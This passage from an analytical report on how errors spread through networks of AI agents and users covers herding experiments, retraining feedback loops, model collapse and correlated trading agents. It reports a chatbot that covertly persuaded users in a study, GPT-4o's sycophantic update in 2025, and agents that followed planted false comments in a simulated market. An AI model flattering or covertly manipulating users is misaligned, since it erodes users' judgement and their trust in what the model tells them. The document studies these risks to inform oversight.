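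All these participants had agreed to talk about the topic. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion on people who hadn't. They gave 3,160 people a general-purpose chatbot, which covertly argued against some users' views on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. After eight weeks, opinions had shifted by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 after a single openly persuasive conversation. On a yes-or-no question, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points respectively, and the 1-point shift was indistinguishable from zero.

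Lack of contact explains part of the gap. The researchers paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week, but basic income came up in only two or three conversations over the eight weeks. Even after they added economic news and suggested topics to the platform, 40% of the treated participants never encountered the argument. If the whole effect came from the other 60%, their shift was still only about 0.06, a sixth of the shift after one open conversation, so a few passing remarks seem to have little effect even on the people they reach.

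These experiments probably understate b for ordinary factual errors, because someone who asks an agent for a delivery date has no earlier opinion to defend and intends to use the answer. Persuasiveness also varies by model. In experiments with 19,145 people, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that Claude models were the most persuasive of the seven models tested. Since b counts people, it can be large even when the effect on each user is weak. An assistant with a thousand users that convinces one in a hundred of something false has b = 10.

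### How strongly users influence agents

Much less is known about c. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which models tended to agree with users and gave up correct answers when users objected. Those studies measure how one model reacts to one user's opinion, which is only part of c.

Users' instructions probably matter more than their opinions, because agents are built to follow instructions and will often act on a false figure in them. c then depends mainly on how many agents each user instructs. On Moltbook, owners had an average of 88 agents each. If every misled owner passed an error to 88 agents, and a and d were 0.6 and 0.3 as before, the network would be above the threshold if b exceeded 0.28/88, or about 0.003, which is one owner convinced for every 300 or so faulty agents. An operator should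 therefore find out which users control many agents, because they are hubs even if they rarely write anything.

### Do people follow the crowd less than agents do?

People would be good at stopping a disturbance if they relied more on their own judgement than agents do. Hashemi and colleagues tested whether they do by repeating Music Lab, a well-known experiment on people, with agents. In the original, published in 2006, Salganik, Dodds and Watts let people listen to 48 unknown songs and download those they liked. Some participants saw how often others had downloaded each song and some did not. The researchers ran several separate "worlds" in parallel to see whether the same songs became popular in each.

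Hashemi and colleagues used 48 newly generated songs and 13 models, with 12,960 agents per model and 168,480 in all. Each agent had a persona with an age, a country and favourite kinds of music. It saw the 48 titles, chose four, read their lyrics and decided whether to recommend each one. For every model there were 17 worlds:

- one in which 1,440 agents saw no recommendation counts, which measured each song's own appeal;
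- eight with 720 agents each, who saw the counts next to titles in random order;
- eight with 720 agents each, who saw the counts and had the most recommended songs at the top of the list.

The counts moved all 13 populations away from their independent preferences. The researchers measured the distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of market shares are identical and grows as they differ more. Averaged over models, the divergence was about nine times the human value when titles were in random order and about four times when popular songs came first. Results also varied more from world to world than they did for people, except that those for GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 varied slightly less when popular songs came first.

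Early choices had a lasting effect. The table shows how well a song's appeal in the world without counts and its popularity among the first 30 agents or people each predicted its popularity in the worlds with counts. For the second prediction, the later popularity excludes those first 30. A value of 1 means perfect prediction.

| Population | Appeal, random order | First 30, random order | Appeal, popular first | First 30, popular first |
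|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Reasoning models, average | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Other models, average | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.12 | 1.00 |

In the Gemma population, the first 30 agents' choices practically determined what the next 690 would recommend. People followed early choices closely only when the list put popular songs first.

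To see whether cascades corrected themselves, Hashemi and colleagues split each world's recommendations into an earlier and a later half and compared each half with the songs' own appeal. Among people, the later half matched appeal better in 15 of 16 worlds. The correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.77 when songs were in random order and from 0.58 to 0.66 when popular songs came first. Among agents, the match improved in some worlds and worsened in others, and the average change was close to zero when popular songs came first.

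More capable models herded less. Across the 13 models, the rank correlation between a general capability score and the divergence was −0.85 when popular songs came first and −0.55 when the order was random. The strongest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.6, so current models may herd even less on a task this simple. Less susceptible models did not necessarily correct themselves, but a model such as GPT-5, whose populations stayed fairly close to their independent preferences, also had less to correct.

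The comparison with people is only rough. Agents read 150 words of lyrics, while people could hear the whole song, so people may have had more evidence to weigh against the crowd's choices. Agents had to choose exactly four songs, whereas people could sample as many as they liked, and herding decreased when Hashemi and colleagues let agents choose 12. People downloaded songs for themselves, while agents recommended them to others. The human experiment with random order also used a grid instead of a list.

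One difference, however, suggests that the true gap between people and agents could be larger. People preferred songs near the top of a list much more strongly than most models did, even when the order was random. Some of what looks like human herding when popular songs came first may therefore be a habit of reading from the top. Only repeating the new experiment with people, using the same songs and rules, would settle how much of the gap is real.

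People may not correct crowds of agents, even if they correct crowds of people. Glickman and Sharot's participants deferred about three times as often to a machine as to a person. The Music Lab participants saw only other people's choices, and the agent experiment included no people, so neither tested how people respond to crowds of agents.

### Experiments with mixed groups

Two experiments put people and agents in the same network. Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, placed statements about whether red meat causes cancer and heart disease on a five-by-five grid. At the start, 14 positions held a statement that it does and 11 held a statement that it doesn't. In each of eight rounds, a new participant at each position read the statement there and those at neighboring positions, chose the one they thought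 the group would most likely agree with, and rewrote it.

The researchers scored each final statement as 1, 0 or −1 and used the variance as a measure of polarisation. It was 0.45 with people only, 0.36 on average with Grok-4-Fast agents only, and 0.20 with half of each. Chance could easily explain the apparent calming effect of mixing people and agents, because the researchers ran the human and mixed networks only once each. They ran the agent-only network 21 times, and the reported statistics imply a standard deviation of about 0.3 between single runs, which is larger than the 0.25 gap between the human and mixed networks.

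Polarisation can also be low after a large cascade. The mixed network began almost evenly divided, but statements that red meat is harmless disappeared. If the surviving side had been wrong, an operator would call this a large cascade. The instruction to choose what the group would agree with also favoured conformity. When agents gave their own opinions instead, their final polarisation was 0.57.

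*The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks* (Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues, 2025) used the same kind of grid for stories. Every position started with a short tale about a man called John whose cat had his lost key, and 879 people and GPT-4o agents rewrote their neighbours' versions over 25 rounds. In the agent-only network, the stories became more alike and drifted towards themes of outer space. In the mixed network, they became more varied and ended up more diverse than those in the agent-only network.

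People tended to keep John, the cat and the key, while agents often dropped them. This suggests that people can slow the drift that comes from agents rewriting one another. But people would also tend to preserve errors in the original, so slowing the drift protects a network only if the original is correct.

### A model that changes abruptly with the share of machines

The experiments compared networks with no agents, half agents and only agents, which is too few steps to show whether the outcome changes gradually or abruptly as the share of agents grows. Contucci, Kertész and Osabutey (2022), in *Human-AI ecosystem with abrupt changes as a function of the composition*, studied this with a mathematical model. Each person or machine holds one of two opinions, say "operate" or "don't operate" on a patient, and everyone influences everyone else. If all members are alike, the average opinion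 m, which runs from −1 to 1, satisfies

m = tanh(Jm + h + Km²)

When K = 0, this is the earlier equation for conforming agents, where J is the strength of imitation and h is the bias. The new term, Km², comes from interactions among three members at once, such as two machines advising one doctor.

If K is positive, these interactions assume that two members who agree push the third towards "operate", even if they agree on "don't operate", and that two who disagree push the third towards "don't operate". This differs from ordinary conformity. Ma, Sudakow and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of feedback Ising model*, describe an equivalent model that is easier to interpret, in which the strength of imitation between pairs is J + Km and so grows as one particular opinion gains ground. This could fit a new tool whose use people copy more readily once it is popular, but an operator would have to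 check that it fits their case.

With J = h = 0, the model's solution jumps when K passes 2.016, from an even split to about 97% of the population holding the same opinion. The share of machines determines how many triples consist of three machines, and in the simplest case only these triples have any effect. The chance that a machine's two partners are also machines is the square of the machines' share of the population, so the effective strength is K times that square. With K = 8, the machines make the same jump when they pass 50.2% of the population.

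In this simple case the people keep their own opinions, but triples that include both people and machines can make people's opinions shift with the machines'. Contucci and colleagues calculated that stronger mixed triples lower the share of machines needed for a jump, while stronger interactions among people raise it. If all triples are equally strong, the share of machines makes no difference. The jump therefore requires people and machines to influence one another differently, and an operator can test whether they do.

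The model leaves out network structure and time, and Contucci and colleagues did not fit it to data. It gives the most likely state in the very long run, which a real population may never reach. With J = h = 0, a small deviation from an even split always dies out, however large K is. A large population that began evenly split would therefore stay that way, just as large groups of conforming agents stay trapped. The model gives a reason to test several shares of agents instead of extrapolating from one, but it gives no usable estimate of where a jump would occur.

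### When checks by users fail

None of these experiments measured how often users stop a faulty action by an agent, so the earlier figure of a quarter is only an assumption. An operator can measure it by planting harmless faults and counting how many of them users catch. If users catch 50 of 200, the estimate is 25%, give or take 6 percentage points. With a = 1.2 before checks, the mean cascade would then be between 6 and 36 agents. The operator also has to measure this under working conditions, because checks that work in a trial can fail in several ways in use.

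A check lowers a only if it comes before the action has affected other agents. Suppose users catch half of the faulty actions they review, but only 30% of actions wait for approval. Users then stop 15% of faulty actions, which leaves a at 1.02, above the threshold. Reviewing the other 70% afterwards can help repair the damage, but the error may already have spread. An error that passes from agent to agent every ten minutes has gone through six generations by the time a user checks it an hour later.

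More actions can have the same effect, even if users review just as carefully. Suppose a user can review 50 actions a day and catches half of the faulty ones she reviews. If her agents take 100 actions a day, she stops a quarter of all faults, and a is 0.9. At 150 actions a day, she stops a sixth, and a is exactly 1. At 200, a is 1.05. An operator who doubles the agents' workload therefore needs more reviewers or a limit on how many actions can go ahead without review.

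Trust weakens users' checks more gradually. If users go from stopping 25% of faults to stopping 20%, a rises from 0.9 to 0.96, and the mean cascade grows from 10 agents to 25. At 15% the network is above the threshold. Agents that flatter their users may speed up this decline. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 study by Cheng and colleagues, in which flattering responses made people trust and depend on an AI system more. Regularly planting faults would show whether users still catch them.

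Checks are least reliable when all users rely on the same agent. Suppose their shared assistant recognises only a quarter of all kinds of error. Users still stop a quarter of faults on average, so a appears to be 0.9. But for any particular error, either every user stops it or none does. For the three-quarters that the assistant misses, a is still 1.2. If the number of agents that each faulty agent affects follows a Poisson distribution, about 31% of those errors grow into large cascades, whereas none would if users' checks were independent. The average catch rate doesn't show this, so an operator should plant the same fault with many users and see whether they all miss it.

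## Retraining on what users say and do: when errors fade and when they grow

A user who misses an error may also pass it on to the next version of the AI model when that version is trained on what she writes, chooses or rates. Retraining can spread people's corrections as well as their mistakes, so this slower feedback loop may either limit a disturbance or make it grow.

### Two equations for the slow loop

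Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, describe a society whose members read one another and AI output, while a developer keeps retraining the AI on what they write. They measure error as the distance between the truth and what a person believes or the AI produces. Five numbers determine what happens to it:

- α, social amplification, is the factor by which errors grow as people pass them to one another.
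- δ, verification, is the share of error that people correct or forget in each round.
- μ, the AI share, is the fraction of people's information that comes from AI.
- κ, filtering, is the share of the AI's error that someone removes before people see it.
- γ, retained data, is the weight of older data in each round of training.

Let E be the average person's error and Q the AI's. A fraction 1 − μ of what a person reads comes from other people, and their errors arrive multiplied by α. The rest comes from the AI, whose error the filter has reduced to (1 − κ)Q. Verification then removes a share δ of the total:

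next E = (1 − δ) · [(1 − μ)αE + μ(1 − κ)Q]

The retrained AI keeps some of its old error and picks up some of people's:

next Q = γQ + (1 − γ)E

The full model has one equation for each person. Bos and Bosi show that tracking only the average is enough in the long run, because repeated exchange evens out the differences between people. Separate communities slow this evening-out but don't change the threshold.

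At the threshold, errors stay the same from one round to the next. The second equation then gives Q = E. Putting that into the first and cancelling E leaves the condition for errors to fade:

(1 − δ) · [(1 − μ)α + μ(1 − κ)] < 1

Suppose α = 1.2, δ = 0.1 and μ = 0.3, with no filter. The left-hand side is 0.9 × (0.84 + 0.30) = 1.026, so errors grow. A filter that removes 10% of the AI's error lowers the left-hand side to 0.999, just enough to restore stability.

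Retained data don't appear in the condition for growth, so they affect only the speed. Without the filter, errors in this example double every 41 rounds if γ = 0.5 and every 94 rounds if γ = 0.9. Retained data can't prevent the growth because, in these equations, they carry the old model's error. Verified data would change the threshold. If the developer adds one error-free text for every nine that people write, the AI ends up with 90% of people's error, which has the same effect as the 10% filter.

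### Why more AI appears to make society safer

If the AI share rises to 60%, the left-hand side falls to 0.9 × (0.48 + 0.60) = 0.972, so errors fade without any filter. The table gives other values for the same α and δ.

| AI share | Left-hand side without a filter | Filter needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.080 | no AI output to filter |
| 10% | 1.062 | 69% |
| 20% | 1.044 | 24% |
| 30% | 1.026 | 10% |
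| 60% | 0.972 | none |

This result comes from the assumption that only links between people amplify errors. An error becomes 1.2 times as large when it passes from one person to another, but does not grow when it passes from the AI to a person. Replacing people's posts with AI output therefore removes amplification.

Without a filter, the expression in square brackets is an average of α and 1, so errors can grow only if (1 − δ)α is above 1. In that case, people would amplify errors among themselves even without AI. So in this model, retraining can't destabilise a society that was stable without it.

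Where a filter is needed, the necessary strength falls as the AI share rises, as in the table. Bos and Bosi state instead that it increases with the AI share if society would be stable without AI. Their formula for the filter does increase in that case, but all its values are below zero, so no filter is needed.

We can test the assumption by letting people amplify AI output too. If they amplify it by the same factor of 1.2, the left-hand side is 1.08 at every AI share, and the apparent benefit disappears. If they amplify AI output by 1.5 but one another's claims only by 1, the left-hand side is 0.9 without AI, so society is stable. It rises to 1.035 at an AI share of 30% and to 1.17 at 60%. Between those two shares, the necessary filter rises from 9% to 21%, which is the pattern Bos and Bosi describe. Glickman and Sharot's participants adopted a machine's answers more readily than a person's,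 so there is little reason to assume that people amplify AI output less.

The benefit also disappears if people check less when they use more AI, as they do in an extension of the model by Bos and Bosi. In the example with an AI share of 60%, errors start growing again once δ falls from 10% to below 7.4%.

These numbers are not reliable forecasts, because Bos and Bosi estimate none of the five parameters. The most doubtful is α. When they derive their equations from people's beliefs, each person averages what she reads, which corresponds to α = 1, and errors then always fade as long as people do some checking. An operator could test whether α is above 1 in a real network by following a sample of false claims and measuring whether they become more extreme or more widely believed as people repeat them. The equations are also approximations for small errors, so they can show that an error starts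 to grow but not where it stops.

### When people's reactions keep a model from settling

People also react to an AI model's output in ways that make it truer or less true. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) studied what happens when a developer retrains a model on outcomes that its predictions influenced. In one of their examples, a bank charges people higher interest if it expects them to default, which makes them more likely to default.

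Suppose 70% of a group of borrowers would default if the bank treated everyone alike. For every percentage point by which the bank's prediction exceeds 50%, higher interest adds a quarter of a point to the actual default rate. The first model predicts 70%, and the default rate rises to 75%. The retrained model predicts 75%, and the default rate rises to 76.25%. Each change is a quarter of the one before, so with repeated retraining the default rate settles at about 76.7%.

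The final model is accurate partly because its prediction helped bring about the rate it predicted. Choosing the model with the smallest error on the data it produces would not help the borrowers either. That model predicts 90% and pushes the actual rate to 80%. It has the smallest error because more extreme rates are easier to predict.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles on a single model if

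sensitivity × smoothness / curvature < 1

Sensitivity is how far people's data can shift when the model's parameters change by one unit. Curvature is how sharply the loss, the penalty for wrong predictions, rises away from its lowest point. The more sharply it rises, the less a shift in the data moves the best model. Smoothness is the most that the slope of the loss can change when the data or parameters change by one unit. Each retraining multiplies the model's distance from the stable model by at most the factor on the left.

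A traffic forecast can fall outside this guarantee. Suppose drivers avoid a bridge whenever the forecast chance of a jam is 50% or more, so no jam forms. When the chance is lower, they all take the bridge and cause a jam. A model retrained each day on only the latest day's outcome will alternate between predicting 0% and 100% forever. Sensitivity has no upper limit here, because a tiny change in the forecast around 50% reverses the outcome.

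Training on all the days recorded so far stops the swings, and the forecast settles near 50%. Farina and Perdomo prove a general version of this in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026). If a learning method does about as well over time as the best fixed model would have done on the same data, then choosing at random among its successive models is stable, however people respond. This holds even when no single stable model exists or finding one would take too much computation. But stable predictions aren't necessarily useful. A forecast of 50% doesn't help drivers decide whether to take the bridge, which still jams on about half of all days.

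Perdomo and colleagues used data on 18,357 people to simulate loan applicants who could alter three of their ten recorded features, such as the number of open credit lines. The model stopped changing within a few rounds of retraining when applicants altered these features slightly, but kept changing when they altered them a lot.

The guarantee doesn't cover language models, because their loss lacks the required curvature. According to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), retraining may still settle if any of the assumptions fails, but it isn't guaranteed to. An operator can check whether it is settling by comparing each change with the one before. Suppose an agent grants 10% of refund requests, customers learn what to write, and the next two versions grant 14% and 16%. The second change is half the first, and if that ratio holds, the rate will settle at 18%. If the third version had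 granted 19%, the changes would be growing, and the operator should find out why before retraining again.

### How user ratings helped to make GPT-4o flatter people

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, after training it partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

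OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company trains its models by scoring their replies on several signals and making high-scoring replies more likely. The update added user ratings as a signal, and users sometimes prefer agreeable replies. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

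OpenAI then gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update because of the users' response.

Users also helped correct the mistake. OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April and spent the weekend watching how people used the model and what they reported. By Sunday it was clear something was wrong. That night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

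A user rates one reply, usually just after reading it, while a complaint can reflect days of use. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. An operator who trains on ratings could also ask some users a week later whether the advice was good, and keep their answers out of training as an independent check.

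The episode doesn't show how much the ratings contributed. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI's early assessment was that changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have combined to cause the problem. The episode also covers only one pass through the loop, because OpenAI withdrew the model before training a successor on people's reactions to it.

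### What repeated selection by users does

A small user preference can come to dominate a model's replies if users' choices are its only training data. Suppose that 10% of a model's replies are flattering. Users see two replies at a time, and when only one is flattering, they choose it 55% of the time. If the developer trains each new version only on the chosen replies, a share p of flattering replies becomes p × [1 + 0.1(1 − p)] in the next version. The share takes about 44 rounds to rise from 10% to 90%.

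Data from outside the loop limit this growth. If a tenth of the training data is a fixed reference set in which 10% of replies are flattering, the share stops rising at 28%. If half is reference data, it stops at 11%.

In this example, users' preferences never change. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, also let preferences drift towards whatever the model produces. They trained an image generator on ten kinds of picture, with a formula in place of human users. When the simulated users initially preferred aeroplanes and the training data contained only their choices, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10% to more than 95% in 20 rounds. When they initially preferred cats, cats came to dominate instead. The final state therefore depended on the initial preferences, just as it depends on the starting point in a population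 with two stable conventions.

With 90% reference data, all ten kinds stayed close to 10% from either starting point. Wei and colleagues proved that a large enough share of reference data always leads to a single outcome, but their bound is too strict to be useful in practice. Under the experiment's settings, it would allow only about one user-selected picture in ten billion, while the experiment was stable with one in ten.

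The choice of reference data matters as well as the amount. When an evenly mixed reference set supplied half of the training data, each of the four kinds that the researchers wanted to protect ended at 6% to 8% of the output. When a set with more examples of these four supplied only a third of the training data, each stayed above 8%.

Real users have different preferences, but retraining on their choices still converges if the share of reference data is large enough, according to *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025). Several models that learn from one another's output are harder to control. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) analyses this case and, in Wei and colleagues' summary, concludes that well-meant selection may then have the opposite of its intended effect.

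### When models learn from their own output

Models can deteriorate even if nobody selects their output. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) defines model collapse as the decline in performance as developers train successive models on more and more AI-generated data. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) describes two stages that Shumailov and colleagues found in 2024. Errors first accumulate and the model drifts from the original data, and later rare events disappear permanently.

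Rare events disappear because every training set is a limited sample. If each model learns from 1,000 texts written by the previous one, a fact that appears in one text per thousand has a 37% chance of being absent from the sample. Once it is absent, no later model can learn it.

Whether the decline continues depends largely on whether the developer keeps the old data. Suppose the model is a bell curve fitted to 100 numbers, and each later curve is fitted only to 100 new numbers drawn from the previous curve. The expected variance then shrinks by 1% per generation, leaving only 37% after 100 generations. If the developer instead keeps all the earlier numbers and adds the new ones, the expected variance never falls below 98% of the true value, even if every added number is artificial. The 98% figure follows from a bound that *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman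 and Tirer, 2026) proves for bell curves in any number of dimensions. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) had already argued that accumulating data prevents collapse rather than merely delaying it.

Accumulation alone limits the error, but the developer needs fresh human data to remove it. Turgeman and Tirer studied the realistic case in which nobody can tell the new human data from the artificial data. They proved that the fitted curve still converges to the true one if a fixed share of each new batch is human, however small that share is. The share can even shrink towards zero if it does so slowly enough. With batches of equal size, a share that halves whenever the number of rounds doubles shrinks too fast.

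However, errors shrink very slowly when only a tiny share of the data is human. As long as less than half of each batch is artificial, doubling the number of rounds roughly halves the mean squared error of the estimated average. If 90% is artificial, halving that error requires multiplying the number of rounds by about 32. Better detection of artificial text can therefore be worthwhile even where collapse is impossible in theory. Experiments that retrained an image generator with different shares of real pictures gave results in line with the theory.

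*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) seems to contradict this, concluding that collapse generally persists in mixed data unless the artificial share goes to zero. But it compares a model trained on mixed data with one trained on the same amount of purely real data, and doesn't test whether the damage keeps growing from one generation to the next. A model can be permanently somewhat worse and still be stable. *Position* (2025) points out that when data accumulate, the real share can fall towards zero without the error growing indefinitely.

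*Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) cites evidence that adding a small, fixed share of real data isn't enough. This conflicts less with Turgeman and Tirer than it seems, because their result assumes the developer keeps all earlier data and describes what happens as the number of rounds grows without limit.

For a network of agents and users, the weak point in these proofs is what counts as human data. Turgeman and Tirer assume that human data always come from the same true distribution, but in Bos and Bosi's equations, people write down errors they have picked up from the AI. The manager's forum post about the wrong delivery date is human text, but unlike the customs office's own records, it gives the next model no independent information about the date. When developers measure how much fresh data they have, they should therefore count data that the model can't have influenced, rather than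 all data that people typed.

### A model in which people lose their skills

All these models hold people's abilities fixed, but Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026) let them vary in *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*. Their model tracks people's cognitive ability, the quality of the data that people and AI produce, and the capability of AI models. People's ability grows when they think for themselves and shrinks when they hand tasks to AI. Data quality rises with people's ability and falls as AI generates more of the content. AI capability rises with data quality and falls as more AI-generated data enter training.

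Wu and colleagues report a critical level of reliance on AI, which would be a tipping point produced by learning itself. Below this level, people's ability, data quality and AI capability grow together. Above it, people's ability and data quality decline, while AI capability settles at a level with little diversity.

The simulated equations have no such threshold, however. At any fixed level of reliance they are linear, and at every level above zero they have exactly one steady state, which is always stable. At low reliance, the steady-state values are so high that everything seems to grow without limit. As reliance increases, these values fall smoothly. The reported threshold is the level of reliance at which data quality changes most sharply along this curve, so an operator who used it would be looking for a jump where the model predicts a gradual decline.

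Wu and colleagues measured none of their parameters and describe the model as a framework for studying possible feedback, not as a validated account of society. They cite studies in which people who relied on AI or search engines were less mentally engaged or remembered less. Those studies support the assumption that handing over tasks weakens people's abilities, but they don't provide the rates in the model's equations. Estimating those rates would require following the same people for months while varying how much work they hand to AI.

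## Agents built on the same model: the case of financial markets

If retraining introduces a flaw into a model, every agent that runs on it has the flaw, and the agents can fail together without communicating. Shared data or a shared rule can have the same effect. Financial markets are a good place to study this because agents there act for clients, and their trades move prices that everyone else reacts to.

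### Why a thousand agents can amount to three

When many agents make the same kind of decision, their errors partly cancel out. How far they cancel depends on ρ, the average correlation between two agents' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. If each agent's error has variance σ², the variance of the average of n decisions is

σ² · [1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ]

As n grows, 1/n shrinks towards zero, but the variance never falls below ρσ². The table illustrates this for 1,000 agents with σ² = 1.

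| Correlation ρ | Variance of the average | Equivalent number of independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.011 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At a correlation of 0.3, adding another million agents would make practically no difference.

Correlation also makes the branching number R misleading, as it does when all users rely on the same assistant. In the first example with R = 0.9, six agents read each faulty output. If they all run on one model and respond identically, all six repeat the same 15% of errors and no others. R still averages 0.9 across all errors, but it is 6 for that 15%, which spread until there are no new agents to reach.

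An operator can measure ρ by testing agents separately on the same cases, so that they can't influence one another, and correlating their errors. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) shows that for agents already at work, the daily total of their decisions is enough to measure ρ. Each agent's decisions are rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1 before being added up. For 1,000 agents, the variance of this total is 1,000 if they decide independently and about 300,000 if ρ is 0.3. A regulator could therefore measure correlation across competing firms without seeing any single firm's trades. If the correlation is much higher in live trading than in separate tests on the same inputs, the agents are probably influencing one another as well.

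### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Automated traders acted together through prices alone in the flash crash of May 6, 2010, years before anyone built agents on language models. Staff of the two US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, investigated the crash for the official account, the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010).

Shares were already falling on worries about European debt when an institution began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index) worth about $4.1 billion. Its program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. High-frequency traders bought contracts and quickly sold them on to one another. In one 14-second stretch, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. Under the 9% rule,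 the program would respond to 27,000 contracts of trading by selling another 2,430, far more than these traders had kept.

Indices that were already down more than 4% fell another 5% to 6% within minutes. *Crash Cart*, by the CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010), describes how arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, carried the disruption to other trading venues. Many firms that normally stood ready to buy had systems that automatically paused trading after a sharp price move. Each pause was sensible for the firm, but together the pauses left many individual shares without buyers.

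A five-second halt in E-mini trading stopped the fall in prices. Buyers returned and prices began to rise, even though the program kept selling. The crash combined a feedback loop, in which trading volume led to more selling, with a shared rule that made many firms withdraw at the same time.

### Do better models agree more?

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models share errors when they trade. They gave seven models 64 scenarios that varied the gap between a share's price and its true value, the recent price trend, the volatility and analysts' views. For each model, they fitted a straight line relating its orders to the gap. They called the part of each order that the line did not explain "non-corrective", because it doesn't systematically push the price towards the true value.

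This non-corrective behaviour was correlated across models. Its variance was 0.021 for a single model, and averaging over any number of models could not reduce it below 0.010. That implies a correlation of about 0.48, at which averaging over a thousand agents reduces the variance only about as much as averaging over two independent ones. Pairs of more capable models were more strongly correlated. This is compatible with the finding of Hashemi and colleagues that more capable models herd less, because models that ignore one another can still reach the same conclusion.

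The evidence is weaker than the significance tests suggest, because the 21 pairs come from only seven models and so are not independent. A straight-line fit also misses any tendency for orders to level off at large gaps, so models that share this sensible behavior would seem to share an error. Ross and colleagues found no significant effect of sharing a developer, and argue that using models from more companies does not address the main cause. But they list two models from each of four developers, so only about three of the 21 pairs can have shared a developer, which is too few to rule out an effect.

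### When agreement steadies prices

Ross and colleagues then simulated a market for one stock, whose true value jumped from $100 to $120 and later fell to $90. Agents all running on the same model traded alongside "noise traders", which placed random orders. For all three models tested, the price followed the true value more closely as agents replaced more of the noise traders. When only agents traded, the average gap between the price and the true value was between $1.33 and $2.10, depending on the model.

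This supports the view that well-informed agents make markets steadier. Agents that know a share's value buy when its price is below that value and sell when it is above, and if they agree on the value, the price reaches it sooner.

Agents can also correct too strongly. Let λ be the size of an agent's order per dollar of gap between the price and the true value, and δ the amount by which the average order moves the price. Under the simulation's price rule, if all traders are agents, a gap G becomes (1 − δλ)G in the next round. Ross and colleagues measured λ at about 1.5 for the most aggressive model. With δ = 0.5, such agents close three-quarters of the gap each round. With δ = 1, the price overshoots by half the gap but eventually settles. Above δ = 1.33, each overshoot is larger than the last until the agents run out of cash or shares, even though every agent knows the true value. The danger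 is greatest in thin markets, where small orders move prices a lot. Ross and colleagues note that agents increased peak instability while improving average accuracy.

The benefit disappeared when the shared information was false. In every round, each agent read eight comments claiming that the stated value was 25% to 30% too high. With agents alone, the average gap was five to seven times as large as with noise traders alone. Only 42% to 68% of the agents' orders went in the right direction, compared with 100% when the comments were neutral.

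The false comments also told agents to trade on the lower value, so the test partly measured whether agents follow instructions. Each market contained only one model, and every agent read the same comments. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of sharing a model from the effect of sharing data, and a mixture of models might have done just as badly.

### Selling at the same moment

Kohli modelled automated wealth management, in which agents advise clients and trade for them. The simulated clients hold 20 large US stocks. Prices depend on real returns from 1990 to 2022, reshuffled in blocks, and on the effect of the agents' trades. The agents follow fixed rules instead of running on language models, but Kohli set the correlation between their opinions using measurements of real models, including measurements by Ross and colleagues.

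In September 2026, one company had 80.5% of worldwide chatbot use. If agents in wealth management were equally concentrated, and 40% of the variation in their opinions came from clients' personal circumstances, millions of agents would be equivalent to about 2.0 independent investors. Spreading the agents across very many developers would raise this number only to 3.5, because models from different developers also agree.

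The agents also have rules that limit risk. Half of them reduce their holdings when prices become too volatile, and 30% have a rule that halves holdings after a 15% loss. Selling lowers prices, which can trigger more selling. If every fall of 1% triggers sales that lower prices by a further κ%, an initial fall grows by a factor of

1/(1 − κ)

This is the formula for mean cascade size, with κ in place of R. Kohli calculates κ as the product of the agents' share of the market, the fraction of them that follow such a rule, the amount they sell for a given fall, and the effect of those sales on the price. Suppose κ is 0.5 when agents hold 10% of the market. An initial fall in price then ends up twice as large. If the other factors stay the same, κ is 0.8 at a 16% share and the fall ends up five times as large. At 20%, κ reaches 1 and the formula no longer gives a finite limit.

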